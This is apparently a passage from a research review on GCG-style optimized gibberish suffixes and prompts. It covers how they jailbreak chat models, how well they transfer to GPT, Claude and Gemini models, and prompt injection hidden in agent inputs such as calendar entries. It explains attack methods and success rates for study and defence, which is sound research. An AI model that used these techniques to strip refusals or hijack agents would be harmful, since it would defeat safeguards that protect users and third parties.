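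Surprisingly, on Llama-2 a single suffix optimized for many requests worked on 84% of new requests, while suffixes optimized for one request each worked in only 56% of cases. Optimizing for many requests at once may steer the search away from strings that lower the loss for one exact wording but do little else. Chance may also have contributed, because the 56% summarizes 100 separate searches, some of which got stuck, while the 84% comes from one suffix, and another run might have found a better or worse one.

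Success rates also depend on how success is judged. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the attack on newer open models of several sizes. Checking only how the answers began gave much higher success rates than having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge their meaning. This weakness is to be expected because the method optimizes only the opening, and a model can begin with "Sure, here is" and then write nothing useful. The success rate also fell as the models got larger.

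The exact strings are the most interesting result for the question of imitation. On GPT-2, a trigger seemed to control mainly the topic, but with GCG, Vicuna produced the target sentence word for word in 88 of 100 cases. Counting makes this less mysterious. There are about 10⁹⁰ messages of 20 tokens but only about 10⁷² answers of 16 tokens, so on average there are 10¹⁸ messages for each answer. Most messages surely lead to a few common replies, but the surplus leaves room for many exceptions.

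The sentences do not go beyond what people write, so they are consistent with the bound on content. The bound on response is harder to defend, because a person who received 20 tokens of gibberish would be unlikely to answer with one specific threat. However, the optimized message may contain some of the target's words, and a person might also repeat those. The success rates do not show how often the models were repeating words in this way. Both models had also received further training after learning to predict text, so the test does not show what a model trained only to predict text would have done.

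### Readable fragments in the gibberish

Some of the suffixes are partly readable. Zou and colleagues quote part of one that reads, in nearly grammatical English, as a request to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" with it. This is close to the search's goal, although the loss does not reward readable text and the search began with an arbitrary string. Another part mentions a single sentence and the proper use of a colon, which also fits an opening such as "Sure, here is tomorrow's forecast:". They had the impression that suffixes optimized for several requests and models were more likely to have such structure, but they did not count how often it occurs, and they say that many suffixes have less of it.

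Similar fragments turn up in harmless searches. The words that AutoPrompt found for film reviews include "atmosphere" and "dialogue". When Wen and colleagues searched for a prompt that would reproduce a picture of a campfire under the night sky, the result contained "milkyway" and "campfire" among pieces of nonsense. In the *ADAPT* experiments, three people rated how clearly GCG's strings expressed the target feature. Strings that activated the feature more strongly tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.65. Adding a penalty for unlikely text did not make the strings noticeably clearer. In these cases, the meaningful words seem to be there because they help produce the result being optimized.

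A suffix that contains a legible instruction is weaker evidence against human-like behaviour than pure noise would be, because a person could also make out a garbled request to start with "Sure" and might go along with it. But if only the readable part mattered, asking in plain English should work at least as well, and Zou and colleagues describe earlier attempts to do this with chat models as only marginally successful. The surrounding tokens must therefore contribute something, as the fragments around the topical word did in GPT-2's trigger.

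The unreadable tokens have something in common with ordinary language, though they are not simply a disguised version of readable ones. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compared optimized prompts with natural ones and found that models depend on punctuation and nouns to a similar degree in both. A model may therefore process gibberish in some of the same ways as normal sentences, even when a human reader can't make sense of it.

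## Whether a suffix found on one model works on another

GCG needs a model's gradients, and companies do not release those of their commercial assistants. A GCG suffix can therefore affect these assistants only if it transfers from an open model. If a suffix found on one model has the same effect on another company's model, the cause is probably more than an accident of one set of parameters, and might be something that every model learns by predicting human text. Two studies, from 2023 and 2025, seem to disagree about how often suffixes transfer.

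### The transfer results of 2023

To find suffixes that would transfer, Zou and colleagues ran GCG on several open models at once, using 25 harmful requests. Two runs used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and a third also included two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They tested the three resulting suffixes on five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 388 other requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

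| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
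| Ensemble | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

For the ensemble row, the researchers tried the three short suffixes and the long one on each request and counted a success if any of the four worked. If four suffixes each made the weather model answer a different quarter of the questions, each suffix would work 25% of the time, but the ensemble rate would be 100%. The ensemble row therefore shows what an attacker with four tries could achieve, and overstates how well any one suffix transfers. The PaLM-2 figures are inflated further, because the researchers counted a success if any of eight answers to a prompt was harmful.

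The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-4. The table gives 46.9%, the overview of results gives 53.6%, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. The table is the safest to rely on because the conditions are clear only there.

Joining the suffixes raised the attack's success rate a great deal on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the message and asked the user to clarify it. A person who received a request followed by about sixty tokens of junk might well do the same.

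Success varied widely between models, from 87% of the 388 requests on GPT-3.5 to 2% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspect the rate was high on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and attacks on image classifiers often transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. They also noticed what looked like a filter in Claude's chat interface that blocked some requests before the model could answer.

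They also found that a longer search can make a suffix transfer worse. In the first half of the run on the Vicuna and Guanaco models, the loss fell steeply and success on the commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on the commercial models began to fall. They call this a sign of possible overfitting. If so, the later swaps exploited details of the source models that other models do not share.

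### Thirteen open models in 2025

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Six of them, two each from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, had been trained for safety through preference optimization. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had been fine-tuned only on example answers.

Some chat models answer many harmful requests without any suffix, so Meade and colleagues measured how much the suffix changed the success rate. A model that answers 30% of the requests without the suffix and 35% with it scores 5 points. They counted any decrease as zero, so chance could only raise the averages.

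They used the same combinations of source models as the 2023 study, found three suffixes for each, and tested them on the same 25 requests used to find them. This should have made success easier, because the suffixes did not have to work on new requests. Yet the average change was close to zero on all six preference-optimized models. The suffixes transferred to some of the other models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, but not to all.

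Searching on the preference-optimized models themselves did not produce suffixes that transferred. Suffixes found on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, although both models come from the same family. The failure from the larger model to the smaller is weaker evidence against transfer, because suffixes found on the 13B model raised its own success rate by only 4 points on average, so there was hardly any effect to transfer.

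### How to recognize a success

The two studies also judged answers differently. The 2023 study used an automatic check that searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, including "Sorry", "I cannot", "illegal" and even "Hello!", and counted a success if it found none. Applied to the weather model, this check would count "Weather is what happens in the sky" as a success, though it contains no forecast, and "Sorry about your picnic, but it will rain at noon" as a refusal.

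Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a language model that classifies text as harmful or harmless. They compared its labels with human judgements on 256 answers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A weakness of Llama-Guard is that it labels a toxic answer harmful even if the answer has nothing to do with the request.

The choice of judge can change the conclusion about transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that weaker judges greatly overestimated transfer because they often counted harmless answers as successes just for not being refusals. They chose a judge that scores both how harmful and how helpful an answer is.

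Even so, the judge does not seem to explain most of the disagreement. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original methods. They searched for suffixes using 25 random requests and 500 steps, tested them on 388 new requests, judged success by phrase matching, and used the best of three suffixes. On the Vicuna models, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, they got rates similar to those of 2023. They found no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which they say the earlier paper gives no transfer rate. In a separate test with phrase matching, they reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but had little success on GPT-4. They conclude that the results do not conflict, and that their study reached a different conclusion because it covered a wider range of models.

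This seems right for Llama-2-7B-Chat. For Gemma and Starling, overfitting may have contributed, because the main experiment ran for about 1,730 steps on average and the 500-step replication did not include these models. The GPT-4 result is hard to interpret because Zou and colleagues had shown their findings to OpenAI before publication, and the company may have changed its system in the meantime.

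### Measurements from 2026

The commercial models still differ in much the same way. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded on the first try in 98.3% of cases on GPT-3.5, 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated tries raised these rates only to 99%, 15% and 2%. The suffixes must have been optimized on other models, since nobody outside the companies can compute gradients for these three.

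Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested transfer on a task other than removing refusals. They hid an instruction in material that an AI agent would read while working for its user, such as a calendar entry, and surrounded it with gibberish from a GCG search on the small open model Qwen3-4B. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the hidden instruction. They tested transfer only for gibberish that had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B.

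Gibberish found by searching over many tasks at once succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and between 22% and 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gibberish may not account for all of the success within the Qwen family, because in two of the four task areas the hidden instruction alone worked on Qwen3-4B in about 20% to 25% of attempts.

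### Distillation and shared training text

If distillation explains transfer, a suffix found on a student model should work especially well on its teacher. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by distilling Claude and GPT-4. They did try suffixes found on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers, and these transferred better than suffixes from their other sources. However, they report an average over several commercial models, so it is unclear whether success rose on Claude itself.

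Angell and colleagues ran a more direct test with three pairs of open models. In one pair, Qwen-2.5 14B was the student and Gemma-2 27B the teacher. The student was trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus 5,120 of its own refusals to keep it from losing them. They never gave the teacher a harmful request. In all three pairs, GCG suffixes found on the student after this training worked better on the teacher than those found before it. This is good causal evidence that distillation increases transfer. It also shows that a student can acquire a teacher's weakness to gibberish by copying only its answers to normal questions.

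Distillation is consistent with the high rate on GPT-3.5, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. The Vicuna suffixes also worked on about a third of requests to PaLM-2, which was not Vicuna's teacher. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 base model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat and used it as one of their 21 source models, but suffixes from even the best source almost never worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

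Shared training text would explain why suffixes transfer between models that never learned from each other. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal among models trained on similar sources. If so, models with more training text in common should share more suffixes. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) give evidence for one step of this argument in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small models, including language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories, and varied how much training data each pair shared. More overlap generally made the models' internal representations (the lists of numbers a model computes from an input) more similar. They did not test suffixes.

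The other step would be to show that models with similar representations share suffixes. Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models and found that strong attacks on one model reliably transferred to very similar models. But their test set combined 33 kinds of attack, many of them written in readable language. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) examined GCG suffixes specifically. Within a model family, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the pairs of models ranked in the same order on both measures. Between families it was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. If shared text explained transfer, the correlation should have been positive in both cases. Models in a family usually also share a developer and a post-training recipe, so shared text may explain little of even the 0.91 correlation.

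*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a suffix found on one model to work on another. If two networks compute the same output for every input, any text that works on one must work on the other, however different they are inside. The paper argues that networks trained on similar data learn similar functions. The argument is weakest where it requires the same output for every input, because training leaves a network's response to gibberish largely undetermined.

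In their own experiment, they took 16 models that accept both pictures and text, found suffixes on two at a time, and tried them on the other 14 without any pictures. A single suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Suffixes appeared to transfer better between systems built on the same language model.

### How well the target model learned to refuse

If suffixes transfer because safety training is weak, success should depend mostly on the target model. Suffixes from many sources should work on a model whose refusals are easy to remove, while almost none should work on a well-trained one. Transfer should also be more likely from well-trained models to weaker ones than the reverse, since a suffix strong enough for a well-trained model has a good chance of working on a weaker one.

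In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models by running 100 searches for each of 100 harmful requests. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5, which they describe as less aligned, much more often than the reverse. Shared text and similar representations can't explain this difference alone, because these similarities are the same in both directions.

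The choice of target mattered in other experiments too. When Wertheizer and colleagues tried suffixes from 20 source models on five targets, Mistral-7B was the most vulnerable, with a success rate of 36%. Meade and colleagues found that vulnerability depended mainly on the kind of safety training. After 100 steps of a search run directly on each model, suffixes had raised the success rate by at least 40 points on the models trained on example answers, but not at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models. The model trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers refused ordinary harmful requests almost as well as Llama-2-7B-Chat did, but its refusals were much easier to remove.

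Preference optimization does not guarantee resistance. GPT-3.5 had also gone through it and was still vulnerable. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one with preference optimization and one with example answers, and suffixes worked about equally well on both. They suspect the model was too small or had too little data for preference optimization to make a difference.

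The target's safety training seems to have the largest effect on whether a suffix transfers, and distillation can raise the transfer rate further. The evidence that shared training text matters is the weakest, because nobody in these studies varied how much text two models shared and measured the effect on transfer.

### What transfer implies about text predictors

Transfer shows that some suffixes exploit a weakness that several models share, but not that the weakness comes from predicting human text. Nearly all these experiments used aligned models and counted how often a suffix stopped them from refusing, so the shared weakness may lie in post-training. The models are also not independent, because many were trained on similar web pages and some on one another's answers.

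A model can have suffixes that work on it even if those found on other models fail. Suffixes found on other models failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the 2023 search on that model itself found one that usually worked. Every language model could have such suffixes even if no two models shared any.

Poor transfer may be stronger evidence against the bound on response than good transfer. Suppose two pretrained models both imitate the same web writers very well. After the same gibberish, each should give a continuation roughly the same probability as those writers would, so the models should roughly agree. If one writes a soup recipe and the other a train timetable, at least one of them is not responding as the writers would. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because both models might have learned a real pattern in human text, or similar networks might make similar mistakes. Scrambled text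 that still has a meaning is a separate case, since models may agree on it simply by recovering that meaning.

The low transfer rates between aligned models are inconclusive, because these models may differ mainly in how firmly they refuse. There is little evidence from models without safety training. The 2019 trigger for GPT-2 also worked on a larger GPT-2 and on OPT-350M. Zou and colleagues mention another experiment, in which about half of a set of three-token prompts found on GPT-2 also made a later OpenAI model, davinci-002, write toxic text. But in both cases, part of the effect may come from a readable word, which two models may react to in the same way even if they process the rest of the prompt differently.

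## Gibberish prompts that make models write ordinary sentences

Harmless target outputs help separate weaknesses in safety training from weaknesses in how language models process text. No safety rule stops a model from writing the first sentence of an encyclopedia article, so gibberish that makes it write one must work by some means other than overcoming refusal.

### 800 target texts

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, collected 800 target texts, 200 each from the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the first sentences of corporate emails, and the toxic strings in AdvBench. For each target, they used GCG to search for a 20-token prompt that would make a chat model write it. They attacked two sizes each of Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat and counted an attack as successful if the output contained the exact target. The table gives success rates in percent.

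| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Toxic strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71 | 44 | 35 | 77 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

Some failed attempts came close to the target sentence. One target described *Moskva* as an album by a Russian pop group, and Vicuna wrote the same sentence about a different Russian band. In another failed attempt, Llama-2 called the message cryptic and offered an interpretation, as a puzzled person might. Chat models typically reply to completely random input by saying that the question makes no sense. They therefore respond to most gibberish in a fairly human way, and the search has to find exceptions.

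Gibberish prompts were easier to find for short target texts. With targets of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B. With targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% on Vicuna-7B and below 10% on Llama-2-7B. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the gibberish mainly influences the first few tokens of the answer, after which the model relies more on what it has already written. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences.

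Predictable text was also easier to produce. Wikipedia and AdvBench, the two sources with the highest success rates, had the lowest average perplexity. When the targets were random strings of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. Cherepanova and Zou also used 60 facts from the Harry Potter books as targets for a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The success rate fell from 66% on the original model to 36% on this version. Gibberish apparently works best when the target is text the model was already likely to write.

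The toxic strings were the easiest targets for all four models, although the developers had trained these models to avoid such text. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training may not cover inputs so unlike ordinary language. This is plausible, but the toxic strings are also very predictable, which could have made them easier targets, perhaps because a language model wrote most of AdvBench, their source. The results give no sign that safety training protected the toxic targets, but they do not show that toxicity itself made them easier.

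The model can produce the exact target sentence every time even if it assigns the whole sentence a low probability, because the researchers had it choose the most probable token at every step. On Llama-2-7B, the average loss on the Wikipedia targets after gibberish was 0.60 per token. At that average, a 15-token sentence has a total loss of 9.0, or a probability of about one in 8,000. If the researchers had sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the model would rarely have produced that exact sentence, though it might have produced many similar ones. People asked to continue a garbled text would also give many different answers, so an exact match alone is weak evidence of whether the model's probabilities differ from theirs.

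The study also helps answer whether the prompts simply contain the words that the model then writes, which the original GCG experiments left open. On average, only about 2 of a prompt's 20 tokens also appeared in the target, and prompts with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful. However, some of the other tokens were clearly relevant. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "ipedia", which never appeared in the targets, and some prompts for headlines included "news" or "title". These tokens indicate what kind of document comes next, which helps a model that has learned to continue documents.

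### Fragility

Cherepanova and Zou then made small changes to prompts that had worked. According to the paper's introduction, fewer than 20% still worked after a single token was removed. The detailed results give only a looser figure. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the prompts, so up to 30% may still have worked. Changing two or more tokens broke over 90%, and deleting all the punctuation broke 97%.

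A person who had understood a message would seldom change their reply because a bracket was missing. But the test counts any change to the target sentence as a failure, so a prompt that still produces a sentence about the right album, with one word different, scores the same as one that produces unrelated text. Ordinary prompts might also do badly on such a strict test, so the fragility of gibberish prompts means little unless ordinary prompts are tested the same way.

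### Pretrained models and "evil twins"

All four models in that study were chat models. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues tested pretrained models, including Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. For each of 5,000 short Wikipedia passages, they searched for a prefix of up to 10 tokens that would make a chosen token the most probable continuation. They succeeded over 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage. When they chose a token from anywhere in the model's likelihood ranking, the success rate on Falcon-7B was 46%. A prefix of four tokens or fewer was sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

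Pretrained models are therefore easy to steer toward a single token but much harder to steer toward a whole sentence. The 46% is a lower limit, since searches can miss strings that work.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that had the same effect as a normal prompt. They call such a string an "evil twin" of the prompt. Instead of requiring one exact answer, they compared how probable many different answers were after the two prompts. They sampled 100 answers to the original prompt and estimated

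D = average of [log P(answer | original) − log P(answer | twin)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two prompts give every answer the same probability. For example, suppose a model asked to name a soup says "leek" half the time and "tomato" half the time. After the gibberish, it says "leek" with probability 0.4, "tomato" with probability 0.1, and something else the rest of the time. Then D is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.92.

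The main experiment used Vicuna-7B and 100 everyday instructions. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed the sampled answers to GPT-4 and had it guess the instruction. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The gibberish prompt, "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" with a few Cyrillic letters in the middle, had a divergence of only 4.4. The original answers were typically about 80 times less probable after the gibberish than after the original instruction, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's fluent question. These factors are large because small differences multiply across an answer's many tokens.

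The comparison somewhat favours the gibberish, because the search directly minimized the divergence while GPT-4 was only guessing. The search also worked much better from a readable starting point. It improved on GPT-4's guess for 92% of the instructions when it started from that guess, but for only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

Many of the twins are also easier to read than they first appear. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", Hungarian for "two". A patient reader could work out most of the request. This may be why the twins transferred fairly well. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna to other companies' models and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original instruction. Gemini Pro got the top mark for 75 of them, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3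 Haiku for 36.

They also searched for twins on Pythia, a family of open pretrained models from the research group EleutherAI. These searches started from arbitrary tokens. The twins were loose matches, with an average divergence between 13 and 21 depending on the model's size.

The Pythia models are useful for studying transfer because all sizes learned from the same text in the same order. Twins found on the 6.9-billion-parameter model had an average divergence of 18.0 on the 70-million-parameter model, compared with 13.3 for twins found on the small model itself. Twins found on the small model averaged 28.5 on the large one, compared with 19.7 for the large model's own twins. Melamed and colleagues conclude that twins transfer well from larger models to smaller ones but poorly the other way. However, part of this difference arises because close twins are harder to find on large models.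 Even with identical training text, transferred twins had a higher divergence than the target model's own twins, by 35% from large to small and 44% from small to large.

### What the tokens do

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analyzed such prompts. They gave Pythia-6.9B passages from Wikipedia and recorded its continuations, excluding any that closely matched the real article because the model might have memorized them. They then searched for 10-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations, and found 208 gibberish prompts, with continuations averaging about eight tokens. They repeated the main tests on two other sizes of Pythia and three OLMo models. Five of the six models had only been pretrained.

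First, they removed tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. One prompt read

pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat embry "

with one more token that does not print properly. Pythia continued it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Half of the tokens turned out to be unnecessary, and 'pulls Ryan critics embry "' had the same effect. The search probably leaves such tokens in because it has to fill ten positions. Nearly half of the removable tokens were digits, punctuation, code fragments or other non-words, compared with about a quarter of those that had to stay.

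The researchers then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training text. They distinguish four roles:

- **The last token** has by far the most influence, and almost any replacement changes the continuation completely. In the film example it is an opening quotation mark, which naturally leads to a quoted remark.
- **Keywords** have few substitutes, and these tend to be related in meaning. For instance, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".
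- **Fillers** have many substitutes, often unrelated in meaning, but the model needs some token in that position.
- **Removable tokens** make no difference and can go.

Another prompt shows the difference between keywords and fillers. It ended with "feather 517 chant collectively", and Pythia continued ", as if they were a single bird." Replacing the earlier word "Several" with "According" didn't change the continuation, while replacing "feather" with "bands" changed only its last word, from "bird" to "band". In a third prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation's reference from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of those cases, the new word was closer in meaning to the replacement token than the old word was, which is not far above chance.

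The last token is also why gibberish can lead into fluent text. Rakotonirina and colleagues counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in Pythia's training text. Most pairs inside the gibberish never occur there, but the pair formed by the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation is about as common as pairs in natural text. For example, after a prompt that ended with "splash energy", the continuation began with "is transferred".

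*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, by Melamed, McCabe and Huang, found a similar pattern in 17 open models. Removing the most influential token changed the output far more than removing any other, and in the pretrained models this token was most often punctuation. They also trained a small model on simple children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that no words were broken up. Removing the final full stop from the gibberish twin of a sentence about Tom playing in the grass caused a divergence of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for removing the next most influential token, "Bee".

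The four roles do not account for everything. The order of the tokens also matters, not just the last token and a few keywords. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the prompts and compared the new continuations with the old ones using BLEU, a word-overlap score on which identical texts get 1. Shuffling all the tokens gave an average of 0.03, and keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06. They suggest that some neighbouring tokens belong together, such as the two halves of a broken word. The training text gives this modest support. Among neighbouring pairs that occurred there in either order, the prompt used the more common order 60.5% of the time.

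Melamed and colleagues had also expected to find tokens that could be ignored. But when they replaced each of the first six tokens with a marker for an unknown word, the output usually changed more for gibberish than for natural prompts. The two results may be compatible, because the marker is a single and rather unusual replacement, and it may change the output even where hundreds of other substitutes for a filler token would not.

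### Whether people can see which tokens matter

If the model responds to recognizable cues, people should be able to point them out. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, the four authors looked at each prompt together with its continuation and marked whether each token seemed important, labelling 1,971 tokens in all. The tokens they judged important had a median of 2 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged. For the other tokens, the paper's text gives a median of 15, but its full results give 35. The higher figure is probably correct, since 15 is also the median for all tokens together.

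The researchers could therefore tell fairly well which tokens mattered, but it helped a lot that they knew the theory they were testing and had already seen the continuation. Once someone knows that the model wrote about a film, picking out "critics" is much easier than predicting a film review from "pulls Ryan critics embry". Their judgements also differed somewhat, with all four agreeing on 63% of a sample of about 50 tokens, compared with the 12.5% expected if each had flipped a coin. The test shows that the relevant tokens make sense in hindsight, not that a person would have continued the prompt in the same way.

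### An alien code or scattered cues

These results may mean that language models have something like a private language, in which strings that mean nothing to people have definite meanings. Alternatively, models may treat gibberish as they treat any other text, using whatever cues they can find to predict what comes next.

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) gives the best evidence for a private language. In its experiments, two pretrained OPT models completed facts, such as which continent a place belongs to, after prompts of about five tokens. Prompts written by people led to the right answer about 29% of the time on both models. Gibberish from AutoPrompt, the predecessor of GCG, did so 43% of the time on the smaller model and 46% on the larger one. The gibberish was also far less predictable than the human prompts, with a perplexity in the tens of thousands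 instead of the hundreds. Gibberish and human prompts mostly activated different units in the models. On a scale from 0 to 100, their overlap was between 13 and 26, compared with 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural language.

The higher accuracy is unsurprising, because the search could tune each prompt on up to 1,000 examples of the fact in question, while the human prompts were simply paraphrases. One of the gibberish prompts for continents contained the word "Antarctica", which indicates what kind of answer should follow and may also make a frequent answer more likely. The different activations are harder to explain, but they don't have to mean that the gibberish is a secret code, since the same question in French and English would presumably activate partly different units too.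 *Demystifying optimized prompts* also found that natural and optimized prompts were easy to tell apart by a model's activations. But switching off the most distinctive activations generally changed the outputs for both kinds of prompt by similar amounts. If the model had a separate pathway used only for gibberish, switching it off should have changed the outputs for gibberish much more.

*Evil twins are not that evil* shares three of its four authors with the earlier paper on OPT, and its results favour scattered cues. It applies the same tests to the original Wikipedia passages and finds much the same pattern. Over 99% of the passages could be shortened without changing the continuation, by an average of 61% of the tokens, and what remained was often no longer grammatical. Keeping only what Pythia needs for its next few words thus turns normal text into something like gibberish. The last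 token was again the most important. Shuffling was just as destructive, with overlap scores of 0.02 when all tokens were shuffled and 0.03 when the last one stayed fixed. Natural prompts therefore fail as badly as gibberish when shuffled, which supplies the comparison that the fragility test lacked, at least for word order.

*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) deliberately added so many typing errors to a translation request that only the names of the two languages and the sentence itself remained legible. The models sometimes asked for clarification but often translated the sentence anyway. A person who saw a German sentence followed by "English:" might do the same without reading the instruction.

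There remains the question of why the search finds gibberish if a readable prompt would also work. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the cause is what the search measures. GCG looks for a prompt q that makes an answer a probable, so it maximizes P(a | q). Someone who wanted to know which question probably led to the answer would use Bayes' rule,

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) · P(q),

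which also takes into account how likely the prompt itself is. Suppose a gibberish string gives the answer "leek soup" a probability of 0.9, but the string itself has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵. A normal question gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and has a probability of 10⁻¹² itself. GCG prefers the gibberish, while Bayes' rule prefers the question by a factor of more than 10³². Since there are vastly more unreadable strings than readable ones, a search that ignores P(q) will almost always end up among the unreadable ones.

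Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this with 371 trivia questions on a small Llama model. Adding P(q) to the score did not make GCG's prompts readable when the search started from random tokens. A different method produced mostly readable questions. It starts with a plausible question and repeatedly proposes small edits, accepting or rejecting each based on both probabilities. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", it produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". An AI judge preferred this method's question to those of three other methods in 329 of the 371 cases. The readable questions made the answer slightly less probable than the original human questions did, while plain GCG's gibberish often made it more probable.

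This explains why the search finds gibberish, but not why the model responds to it so strongly. Scattered cues account for the topic, the type of document and the first word of the continuation, but not for why the prompt still needs a filler with no apparent meaning. One possible reason is that the gibberish contains many tokens that are rare in the training text, as *Demystifying optimized prompts* found for the two models whose training text was available. Training has done less to determine how a model responds to such tokens, so their effects may be partly accidental. On this view, the model predicts text from the cues it recognizes rather than reading the gibberish as a second language, and the search fills the other positions with tokens that happen to push the prediction toward the target.

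The bound on response depends on the accidental part. A person asked to continue 'pulls Ryan critics embry "' might well write a critic's remark about a film, so Pythia's response could be human in its general direction. But a person would have no reason to change the remark because a meaningless token had been removed. None of these studies asked people to continue the prompts, so they don't measure how much of the models' behaviour a human reader would share.

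## A 2025 study of scrambled text that models can still read

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings that look like noise but keep the content of a given sentence, then asked models questions about that content. This tests understanding more directly than using gibberish to make a model write a chosen sentence, where it is hard to tell whether the model has understood anything.

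### A search for text that translates back

For a sentence S, the program looks for a string x that makes a model likely to write S when instructed to turn x into natural language. If M is the model and t the instruction, it tries to maximize

log P_M(S | x, t),

added up over several models and, in the general form, several instructions. The search works much like GCG, but it starts from the words of S in random order, with exclamation marks inserted among them.

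Duan and colleagues searched on two chat models at once, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, so the strings would not depend on one model's peculiarities. Suppose string A gives the original sentence a probability of 0.6 on Mistral and 0.001 on Vicuna, while string B gives it 0.1 on both. The log probabilities add up to −7.4 for A and −4.6 for B, so the program keeps B. Because the two models divide text into tokens differently, the program makes token swaps separately for each, then turns the candidates back into plain text so both models can score them.

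The strings do not preserve everything. Translation recovered the exact original for 56% of the strings in one of the study's two test sets and 66% in the other.

### Invented facts and simple sums

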